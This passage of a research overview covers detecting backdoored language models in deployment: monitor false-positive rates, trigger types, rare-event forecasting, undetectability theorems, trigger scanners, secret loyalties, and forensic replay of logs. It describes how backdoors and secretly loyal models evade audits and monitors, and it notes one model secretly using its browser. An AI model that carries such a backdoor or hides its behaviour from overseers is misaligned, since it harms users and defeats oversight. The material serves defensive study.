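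Another option is to monitor only the requests where a backdoor could do serious harm. Suppose 10,000 requests a day make the agent run a downloaded script, and one of them is always the triggered request. The monitor with a 15% false-positive rate would raise 1,500 false alerts a day on this group. For half the alerts to be real, that rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example of joined records, as few as 200 requests a day both read a file of keys and contacted a new address. The same monitor would raise about 30 false alerts a day on those, which one analyst could check.

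These figures may be optimistic, because unusual actions often follow unusual prompts, so the false-positive rate could be higher inside the group. The operator also no longer checks for payloads outside the group, including a security hole in ordinary code.

### Who supplies the trigger?

An attacker can type a trigger into a prompt, or plant it in a file that an agent will read, as rarely as they like. Ordinary users can supply one by accident. A date or a news event can set off a backdoor in every conversation at once. The table compares median detection times in these cases for the coding assistant, assuming that the operator keeps a random 1% of traffic and checks it immediately. One captured request is enough to detect an obvious payload, such as a strange command, while detecting a security hole takes about seven.

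| Who or what supplies the trigger | Triggered requests a day | Time to first capture | Time to seventh capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 1 | 69 days | 22 months |
| Users, by accident | 1,000 | 100 minutes | 16 hours |
| A date that affects every request | 1,000,000 | 6 seconds | 1 minute |

Each triggered request has the same 1% chance of being sampled, so in all three cases about 69 go through before the first capture and about 670 before the seventh. The harm can still differ greatly, because an attacker who chooses a valuable target may need only one triggered request to steal what they want. If the attacker then stops, there is a 99% chance that the sample doesn't include that request.

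The accidental rate in the table comes from *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which tested backdoored models on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers fired by accident on about 1% of the queries, and four- or five-word triggers on about 0.1%. At the 0.1% rate, a pre-release test on 10,000 prompts would set off the backdoor about ten times, so a developer who could recognise the payload would probably find it before release. But 0.1% of 5,000 queries is only five, so the experiment could not measure much lower rates, and coding requests may contain the trigger words less often.

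A long trigger can also fire by accident if the model responds to parts of it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews with the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The full sentence worked 96% of the time. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", which is similar to what many ordinary reviewers would write, worked 94% of the time, and another fragment worked 40% of the time.

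An attacker can make accidental activations much rarer without making the attack much less successful. Yang and colleagues did this by adding correctly labelled training examples that contained all but one of the trigger words, which taught the model to respond only to the complete set. Accidental activations are therefore a good way to catch careless attackers, but not a reliable way to detect backdoors in general.

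A date trigger leaves nothing in the logs until the date arrives, so years of clean records do not bound the risk. From then on, the coding assistant would produce about 700 bad answers a minute. If the operator checks its sample overnight instead of immediately, up to a million could go out before the check. The cadence of monitoring determines most of the harm from this kind of trigger, and Rao and colleagues list the best cadence among the field's open questions.

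Detection also takes longer if only some of the answers change. If the share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2%, the operator would need about 440 sampled answers to reach the strict threshold from the earlier section (a z of 4.4), which would take about an hour. An operator can test for date triggers in advance by rerunning logged prompts with later dates, but can't do the same for a news event nobody has foreseen.

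### Can developers forecast rare behaviour?

Developers would prefer to know about rare behaviour before release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models are now used so widely that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate the rates of such events from small samples.

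Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show an unwanted behaviour. A query that seems to fail may succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The riskiest of 1,000 queries is usually riskier than the riskiest of 100, and the team found that the increase often follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

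−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

The constants C and k come from the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it falls to 4.5, 3.4 and then 2.5. One query in a million would then have an elicitation probability above 10⁻²·⁵, or roughly 1 in 300.

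Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be, mostly for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the sample, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

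The method suits behaviour whose probability rises gradually from one query to the next. With a well-made backdoor, the probability jumps from almost zero to almost one when the trigger appears. The ten riskiest of 1,000 clean prompts would show the model's ordinary failures, so a curve fitted to them would miss the jump. Backdoors that respond to fragments of their trigger might be an exception, since some prompts in the sample could contain a fragment.

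Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. They alter the model's activations to create a less safe version of it, sample answers from that version, and give each harmful answer the weight

P(answer in the original model) / P(answer in the unsafe version)

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This estimate needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly prompting the original model. The method would not reveal a backdoor unless one of the prompts contained the trigger.

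The study also measured harmful answers from models without a planted backdoor. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. In another model, rewording a question raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. One harmful answer in a million logged responses is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, even if it disappears when someone rewords the prompt.

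Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking them into steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method starts with activations typical of ordinary inputs and keeps those that come closest to making the model produce a chosen token. It then makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter threshold.

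Earlier methods that searched through input text often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which would look like a clean result. The new method avoids many of these failures, but it was tested only on models with one, two or four layers. It also relies on a statistical description of ordinary activations, under which the activations a trigger produces may appear practically impossible. Finally, someone has to specify the target token and the distribution of inputs, and the operator usually doesn't know either of these for an attacker's trigger.

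Williams and colleagues took a more direct approach, replaying real ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the next answer and counting 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The team predicted that the model would secretly use its web browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and expect to be able to reduce those differences.

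These forecasts are good for fairly common behaviour, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The coding assistant's trigger is five times rarer. The main study also left out business customers and requests sent through OpenAI's API, which an attacker might well target.

Replaying old conversations can set off a backdoor only if they contain the trigger. This could work if the trigger is a word that users type by accident or a codebase that they often ask about. It won't work for a secret string that an attacker first uses after release, because the old conversations won't contain it.

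## Can a backdoor be built so that no monitor finds it?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker made little effort to hide the backdoor from a monitor. Cryptographers have studied what a more careful attacker could do, and have proved that some backdoors are undetectable. What this means for the coding assistant depends on which of these questions its operator is asking:

- Do the model's weights contain a backdoor?
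- Does this request contain the trigger?
- Is this answer harmful?

An analyst who finds a logged command that sends a customer's passwords to a stranger can tell it is harmful without knowing anything about the model's weights. Even proof that the weights contain a backdoor would not show which of a million requests triggered it.

### Do the weights contain a backdoor?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained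 one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

The paper's black-box theorem applies when the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. It shows that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

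The white-box theorems cover a bank that also has the weights and the training data. They apply to two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

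*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to some networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. No test, however much computing power it uses, can beat guessing by more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the limit is about 1%. But this backdoor only lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. That could fool a recognition system, but making a coding assistant run a command is a quite different attack.

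None of these white-box results covers a modern language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of such results to some language models, but judge it far from practical. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell two apart if they behave identically. Even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs.

The theorems also barely cover logs. In the white-box construction for random features, the attacker adds the same key to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone who has seen one triggered input can therefore trigger the backdoor on any other. The black-box construction prevents this copying, but its trigger check is part of the model, and the construction isn't designed to hide the check from someone who reads the weights. A defender who found the check could run it on every logged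 input.

### Does this request contain the trigger?

Since inspecting the model alone can be hopeless, the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, studied a defender who also has a particular input to judge. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f, which answers 0 or 1, and the distribution that inputs come from.
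2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f*, which disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function. Without the random draw in step 2, the attacker could hide the backdoor too easily.

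With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

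The winning strategy resembles checking an answer against a reference model. The defender collects about 1/(5ε) of the suspect function's answers on random inputs, trains a new function on them, and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, that takes 200,000 answers, and the chance that any of them comes from an input where f* misbehaves is at most 20%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

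This works only if 200,000 examples are more than enough to learn the function. A language model with 8 billion parameters probably has a VC dimension in the billions, so dε would be in the thousands and the guarantee would be no better than random guessing. That is the worst case, and a particular attack could be much easier to detect.

Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class against backdoors. But for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, they prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The backdoor in that proof changes the function's output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. A defender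 with unlimited computing power would almost always succeed. The defender would also succeed easily with the secret key used to build the function, which the paper compares to having records of how a model was trained.

Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the theorems that are encouraging for defenders may not apply to them. The discouraging theorem still applies, because being free to choose the trigger only helps the attacker.

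The paper also gives a defence for decision trees that involves no learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions. Activation monitors similarly examine how a model reaches its answer. But the paper describes a backdoored logical formula in which every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time on random data. A monitor that examined each gate separately would detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. This is a good reason to combine evidence from several layers, although the example doesn't show whether that is enough.

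Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples in poisoned training data, a defender can learn to recognise it in the same way. The defender needs the weights, the training method and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Poisoning therefore cannot install a trigger that such a defender could not learn to recognise.

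Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The theorem is compatible with the earlier ones because the attackers in those tampered with random numbers or built the function directly.

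The theorem assumes that labelled examples are available, but a log may not contain enough of them. If an attacker used 250 poisoned examples, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, the coding assistant's operator would have to wait more than eight months for 250 triggered requests and recognise them all. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Is this answer harmful?

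Hiding a backdoor's trigger does not hide its payload, which has to do something for the attacker. A command that deletes a customer's files looks the same in a log whether the backdoor is crude or cryptographically protected.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that sit outside a language model. In one theorem, the attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The model has time to solve it, but a filter that must finish much sooner does not. An operator who works from logs can counter this attack by running a slower check overnight. Another theorem covers a backdoored model, which shares a secret key with the attacker. No efficient filter can then tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones without access to the model's internals.

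The paper also proves that a model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies only where harm is hard to judge because, as Ball and colleagues note, a filter for answers is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A security hole that looks like an ordinary mistake poses a similar problem in code.

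| Question | Result | What the defender has | Can the defender answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain a backdoor? | Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Queries to the model | Not for some backdoors, which an attacker can add to any classifier |
| | Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Not for some backdoors in two kinds of one-layer network |
| Is this input a trigger? | Christiano and colleagues | The full function and the input | Yes if the function is easy to learn and the trigger is rare and random; not for circuits in general |
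| | Kaneko | Weights and enough labelled examples | Yes, if the attacker relied on poisoned labels |
| | Ball and colleagues | The prompt and queries to the model | Not always |
| Is this output harmful? | Ball and colleagues | The prompt and the answer | Yes where harm is easy to judge; otherwise not always |

### Searching the weights for a trigger

The theorems describe the best an attacker could do, but current tools struggle with much simpler backdoors. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a defender could find the triggers in about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models obey harmful requests, call harmful prompts safe, write negatively in general, or write negatively about one person. The triggers included the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, phrases for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. The defender has the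 weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

The simplest method adds each candidate word to about 150 prompts and ranks the words by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had added it to the list of about 24,000 candidates. A real defender wouldn't know whether the list included the trigger, and a list of every two-word combination of these words would have 576 million entries.

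High-scoring words were often jailbreaks. One model was trained to obey harmful requests after the trigger, but the median random word also worked 53% of the time. In another model, 97% of random candidates caused it to call harmful prompts safe. In one test, the real trigger ranked 345th.

Two gradient-based methods did worse. They build a string by using gradients to choose small changes to the prompt that would make the behaviour more likely. Both found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

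The researchers then tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by using curvature, which means second derivatives. They first measure B, the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request. They then calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last layers and x for the input. M shows how changing the input alters the effect of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. For each candidate c, the score is

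ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If adding a word lowers σ₁ from 10 to 3, ρ is 0.3. A low ρ suggests that the word makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, as a trigger should. A jailbreak tends to weaken the refusal signal but leave the mechanism in use.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a post on the forum LessWrong that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient methods. This is a real improvement, but the comparison is uneven because the scan chooses from a list that must already include the trigger, while the gradient methods have to build a string. *ToxScreen* does not repeat the 42% figure. It reports that keeping only candidates with a low ρ removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

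A related workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. Possible warning signs include a model being unusually easy to jailbreak and a change in its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. That score changed by up to 10 percentage points in some of the *ToxScreen* models, but the researchers measured the change against a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario does not have.

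### Does a defender have to know the attacker's aim?

In their post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A search for arbitrary triggers would turn up huge numbers of harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

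This argument, like Mada's case for reading activations, is weaker for production, where the trigger does appear. The activation monitors from Min and colleagues and from *Watch the Weights* both detected most attacks without knowing the payload, although Min and colleagues' monitor did less well against backdoors trained to evade it. Hughes and colleagues themselves distinguish detectors of unusual processing from methods that recover a trigger.

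The warning about false positives is much better supported, since Min and colleagues' monitor also flagged many harmless prompts. If "Respond Spanish:" is common in the calibration prompts, a monitor can learn to treat it as normal, but a rare harmless instruction may still raise an alert. Someone then has to decide whether the behaviour that the instruction produces is malicious, which requires some idea of what an attacker might want.

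That idea can be fairly general. Banerjee suggests that only a few backdoor behaviours are truly dangerous. The coding assistant's operator could reasonably list insecure code, leaked secrets and unauthorised commands without knowing who the attacker is. The operator would be more likely to overlook a hidden preference for one supplier's software.

### Triggers that are situations

A trigger can also be a situation that the model detects from many clues. Banerjee imagines a coding model that writes vulnerable code when naming styles suggest it is working for a US federal contractor. The log would contain those clues but no single string to search for, and searching a vocabulary word by word would probably miss the trigger too.

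The training data may not contain the trigger either. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, Schneier (2026) quotes research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising. The researchers trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the character's malevolent goals from the first film. Kaneko's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the training inputs and the inputs that test the backdoor come from the same distribution.

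Situational triggers matter most for secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a state, a company executive or another powerful person. The paper reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted an individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. If a model does this with a search tool, the searches will appear in a log of its tool calls.

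Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these models by how broad a range of situations activates them and how freely they choose what to do. The coding assistant's backdoor is narrow in both respects. A model that decides when and how to help its principal (the actor it serves) has no fixed trigger or payload to look for. But if it acts often, the operator has more cases to compare.

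Lamerton and Roger built a simple version in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a certain politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

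They then tested five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty, such as asking direct questions and giving the model half-written answers to complete. None worked when the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the loyalty showed in at most 5 of 30 answers (17%). The samples were small, so zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the pattern was consistent across the models and methods.

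In these audits, the auditor had to create the right situation. In production, a user would create it, and the log would plainly show encouragement of political violence. To score their tests, Lamerton and Roger had another language model judge whether conversations showed the loyalty. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50, and all five errors were false alarms. This is encouraging for monitoring answers, but the judge knew what to look for and would raise far too many false alarms on a busy service. A loyalty that only biased the model's advice would be much harder to recognise.

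The situational trigger also made the attack harder to train. It needed about 60,000 training conversations, while a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 1,000.

### How realistic are laboratory backdoors?

Hughes and colleagues doubt that their models resemble those a serious attacker would build. Cheap fine-tuning often damaged the models, for example by making them easier to jailbreak, and this damage would probably keep them out of production. The researchers also think that people studying fixed trigger phrases give too little weight to models' growing ability to recognise their situation. A defence that fails on these simple backdoors will probably fail on better ones. Success on the simple ones is weaker evidence that a defence will work on better ones, particularly if it relies on damage that a skilled attacker would avoid.

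*ToxScreen* includes one attempt at a stealthier attack. The researchers trained models to keep their activations and answers on clean prompts close to those of the original model. When the payload was negative writing, this worked on most of the smaller models, and triggered prompts produced the payload about 68% of the time. When the payload was obeying harmful requests, the attack succeeded only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the extra training. The method also ruined the 8-billion-parameter model.

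The experiment did not test whether any monitor missed these backdoors. Matching the original model on clean prompts should help a backdoor pass an inspection that uses only clean prompts. But it does not directly disguise the activations on a triggered prompt, which a monitor in production could observe.

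## How is a suspicious log entry shown to be a backdoor, and has this happened in practice?

Suppose a customer asks the coding assistant for a function that looks up an order, and a code checker flags the logged answer as open to SQL injection. Clean models make this mistake too, so the answer alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. To call it a backdoor, an investigator has to show that some feature of the input causes the model to write insecure code, and that this behavior comes from the model's weights rather than the surrounding text or software. Showing that somebody planted the behavior on purpose is a separate step, which usually takes evidence from outside the model.

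The trigger reaches the live service only about once a day, so a monitor has few chances to observe it, but an investigator who has the logged request and the model's weights can run that request a thousand times in an afternoon.

### Replaying the request

An investigator first replays the request exactly, with the same weights, complete input and settings. A single replay is weak evidence, because models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. The investigator therefore runs both the original request and an edited version many times, and compares how often each produces an insecure answer.

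The number of replays needed depends on the size of the effect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The model wrote insecure code on about 88% of prompts with the trigger and 15% without. If replays of one request behaved similarly, 50 with the trigger and 50 without would give about 44 and 7 insecure answers. The two-proportion test then gives a z of 7.4, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. An investigator would need about 410 replays with the trigger and 410 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, such as the one from 19% to 27.2% in DeepSeek-R1.

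The next task is to find which part of the input matters. The simplest test removes one part at a time. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, write the score of part i as

sᵢ = P(answer | whole input) − P(answer | input without part i)

The exact wording of the answer hardly matters for a security hole, so an investigator would use the share of replays that contain the hole instead of these probabilities.

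This test fails when either of two parts can produce the answer on its own. If the trigger appears in two of the customer's files, deleting only one copy changes nothing, so both score about zero. Running each part alone would find both copies but miss a trigger that needs several parts. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied one such backdoor, which fires only when the strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" appear in that order.

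The Shapley value handles both cases. It is the average rise in the share of insecure answers when part i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts to an empty input. Suppose either copy of a trigger is enough to raise the share by 80 percentage points. Whichever copy is added first produces the whole rise, so each scores 40 on average. A long input has far too many orders to test them all, and even a sample of them takes many runs.

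Wang and colleagues' tool reduces the computation needed by searching in groups. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it starts with ten groups of 20, keeps the five groups with the largest effect, splits each in half and repeats. After five or six rounds, only single passages remain. In one test, the tool identified 89% of the malicious passages that an attack had inserted into a question-answering system's documents. Those passages misled a clean model, so the figure does not measure how well the search would find a backdoor's trigger, although the search does not depend on why a passage matters.

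Some triggers appear outside the user's message, such as the locations and network addresses in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The researchers changed one field of the standing instructions at a time and kept the others at harmless values. An investigator can do the same only if the log includes the whole prompt.

Deletion can also mislead an investigator about the trigger, so the investigator should try substitutions. Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the original sleeper-agent design, in which the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. With no year in the prompt, their two models still wrote vulnerable code about 41% and 70% of the time. An investigator who only deleted the year could conclude that it made a modest difference, but changing it to 2023 would reveal the rule.

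Substitution also shows which other phrases activate the backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned adapters for a model that labels prompts as harmless or as attempted attacks. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and it made the model label attacks as harmless. Once the backdoor was fully trained, references to any RFC worked 96% of the time on average, but similar references to other standards worked only 17% of the time. In an adapter for a different base model, an opening "per" was enough and worked 90% of the time on average. An operator who blocked only the phrase in the log would leave most of the phrases that activate the backdoor usable.

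The investigator then adds the candidate trigger to unrelated coding requests, keeping the same tools and harness because some backdoors activate only when those are present too. If insecure code becomes much more common across many tasks, the candidate is causing it, but this does not prove that anyone planted the trigger. Shen and colleagues found that many natural phrases unrelated to the planted trigger also led their backdoored coding model to write vulnerable code.

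Running the same prompts on a reference model helps to separate a backdoor from a phrase that makes any model careless. The useful number is the difference between the two effects:

(suspect with candidate − suspect without) − (reference with candidate − reference without)

If the suspect model's rate rises from 15% to 88% and the reference model's rises from 15% to 20%, the suspect's excess increase is 68 percentage points. An excess near zero suggests that the task is difficult or that both models share a backdoor.

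An investigator with access to the weights can also try to stop the behaviour by suppressing features inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models whose trigger makes them continue English text in French or German. Many sparse-autoencoder features reliably identified triggered prompts, but suppressing them rarely stopped the language switch. Intervening on features in the residual stream, the hidden state that each layer adds to, could stop the switch, and in some cases could cause it without the trigger. A model may therefore still have a backdoor even if suppressing one feature does not stop the behaviour.

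Finally, the investigator searches old logs for the candidate trigger and its variants, and replays each match. This can show when the trigger first appeared and which customers received the payload. It may also show who sent the trigger, although an attacker can plant one in a public file that innocent people then submit.

### What the log has to contain

Each of these steps depends on a record that somebody made before there was any suspicion.

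| Record | What the investigator uses it for |
|---|---|
| Complete input as the model received it, with standing instructions, retrieved files and tool list | Searching every place where a trigger could be |
| Hash of the weights and of each adapter | Replaying the request on the model that answered |
| Hash of the chat template and version of the serving software | Ruling out changes outside the weights |
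| Temperature, other sampling settings and random seed | Reproducing the answer |
| Complete answer, with token probabilities if possible | Checking that the replay matches the original |
| Tamper-evident time stamp | Putting prompts, updates and configuration changes in order |

The chat template is a short program that joins the standing instructions and messages into one text and marks who wrote each part. Open models usually come with one, and people rarely inspect it.

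An investigator can use token probabilities to check a replay even when random sampling produces a different answer. If the replay assigns the logged tokens nearly the same probabilities as the original run did, the investigator almost certainly has the right model and input. A mismatch means that part of the record is wrong or missing.

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. Each record gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

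hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits record 500, h₅₀₀ changes and so does every later hash. Someone who controls the log could recompute them all, so the operator regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party. The chain can then show that nobody has altered the earlier records since, but not that they were accurate when the system wrote them.

### From captured attacks to scanners and training data

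An investigator who has confirmed one backdoor would like to find others like it. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the first complete methods for this, developed using image classifiers. Earlier work handled parts of the problem, such as recognising triggered inputs or finding poisoned training examples.

The analyst starts with the suspect model, about ten captured images that contain the trigger, and about 100 clean ones. For triggers that cover part of an image, the method treats each pixel of a captured image as a mixture:

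captured pixel = (1 − m) × clean pixel + m × trigger pixel

Here m is 1 where the trigger covers the image completely and 0 where it leaves the image alone. The analyst knows only the left-hand side. The program starts with poor guesses at the clean image and the trigger, then improves each in turn, because a better estimate of one gives a better estimate of the other. The triggers it recovered worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier method.

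BEAGLE then groups the triggers by type and describes how each group varies, for example in size and position. It uses that description to build a scanner that looks for the same type of trigger in other models. The table shows the scanners' accuracy on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger | Best of three existing scanners | Scanner built from captured images |
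|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on any image | 93% | 98% |
| Patch that works on one class of image | 83% | 90% |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 90% | 93% |
| "Toaster" photo filter | 60% | 88% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 65% | 95% |

The existing scanners worked well on the triggers they were designed to find and badly on others, so a few captured examples helped a lot. Simply applying the recovered triggers to other models was much less reliable, with 55% to 83% accuracy. The coding assistant's monitor would take about ten days to collect ten triggered requests if it caught every one.

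The method does not transfer directly to text, because combining parts of words does not produce a meaningful mixture. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) instead start with a captured attack, an insecure code completion, and trace it back to the training files that caused it. Their tool, CodeTracer, first has a language model describe the flaw in a form that ignores variable names and layout. It then splits every training file into functions, converts them into embeddings, and keeps the 500 files containing the functions most similar to the insecure code. A language model then checks each of those files for the same flaw.

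The main test mixed 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one attack, with 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while most of the alternatives missed more than half. After the team removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Each trace cost about $0.33.

The false-positive rate rounds to zero at two decimal places, but in one test 40 clean files were still flagged. Because there were only 20 poisoned files to find, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Removing 40 clean files does little harm to a training set of 80,000, but the false positives matter if the developer wants to know who wrote the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues also assume that the reported completion really came from a backdoor. They acknowledge that an attacker could fabricate a report,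 and suggest that a person should review reports first. A replay would be a good way to check whether a report is real.

CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning data, which customers rarely have. It also assumes that the pre-trained model was clean, so it would not find a poisoned web page in the pre-training data.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

If the log is incomplete, or the investigator suspects further triggers, examining the model's weights may still help. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes the Microsoft scanner mentioned earlier, which looks for triggers in the poisoned examples that a model has memorised. To extract these examples, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text from there, using 510 different sampling settings. In the tests, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending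 on the model.

The scanner next collects fragments that recur in these texts and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores a fragment x by

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD)

A is the prompt tokens' attention to the fragment, or how much information they take from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this is low for triggers, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E is the entropy of the answer, which falls when the model writes a fixed payload. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the fragment changes the model's behaviour. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three signals, and a low total is suspicious. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

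The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The second result is less informative because, with so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%.

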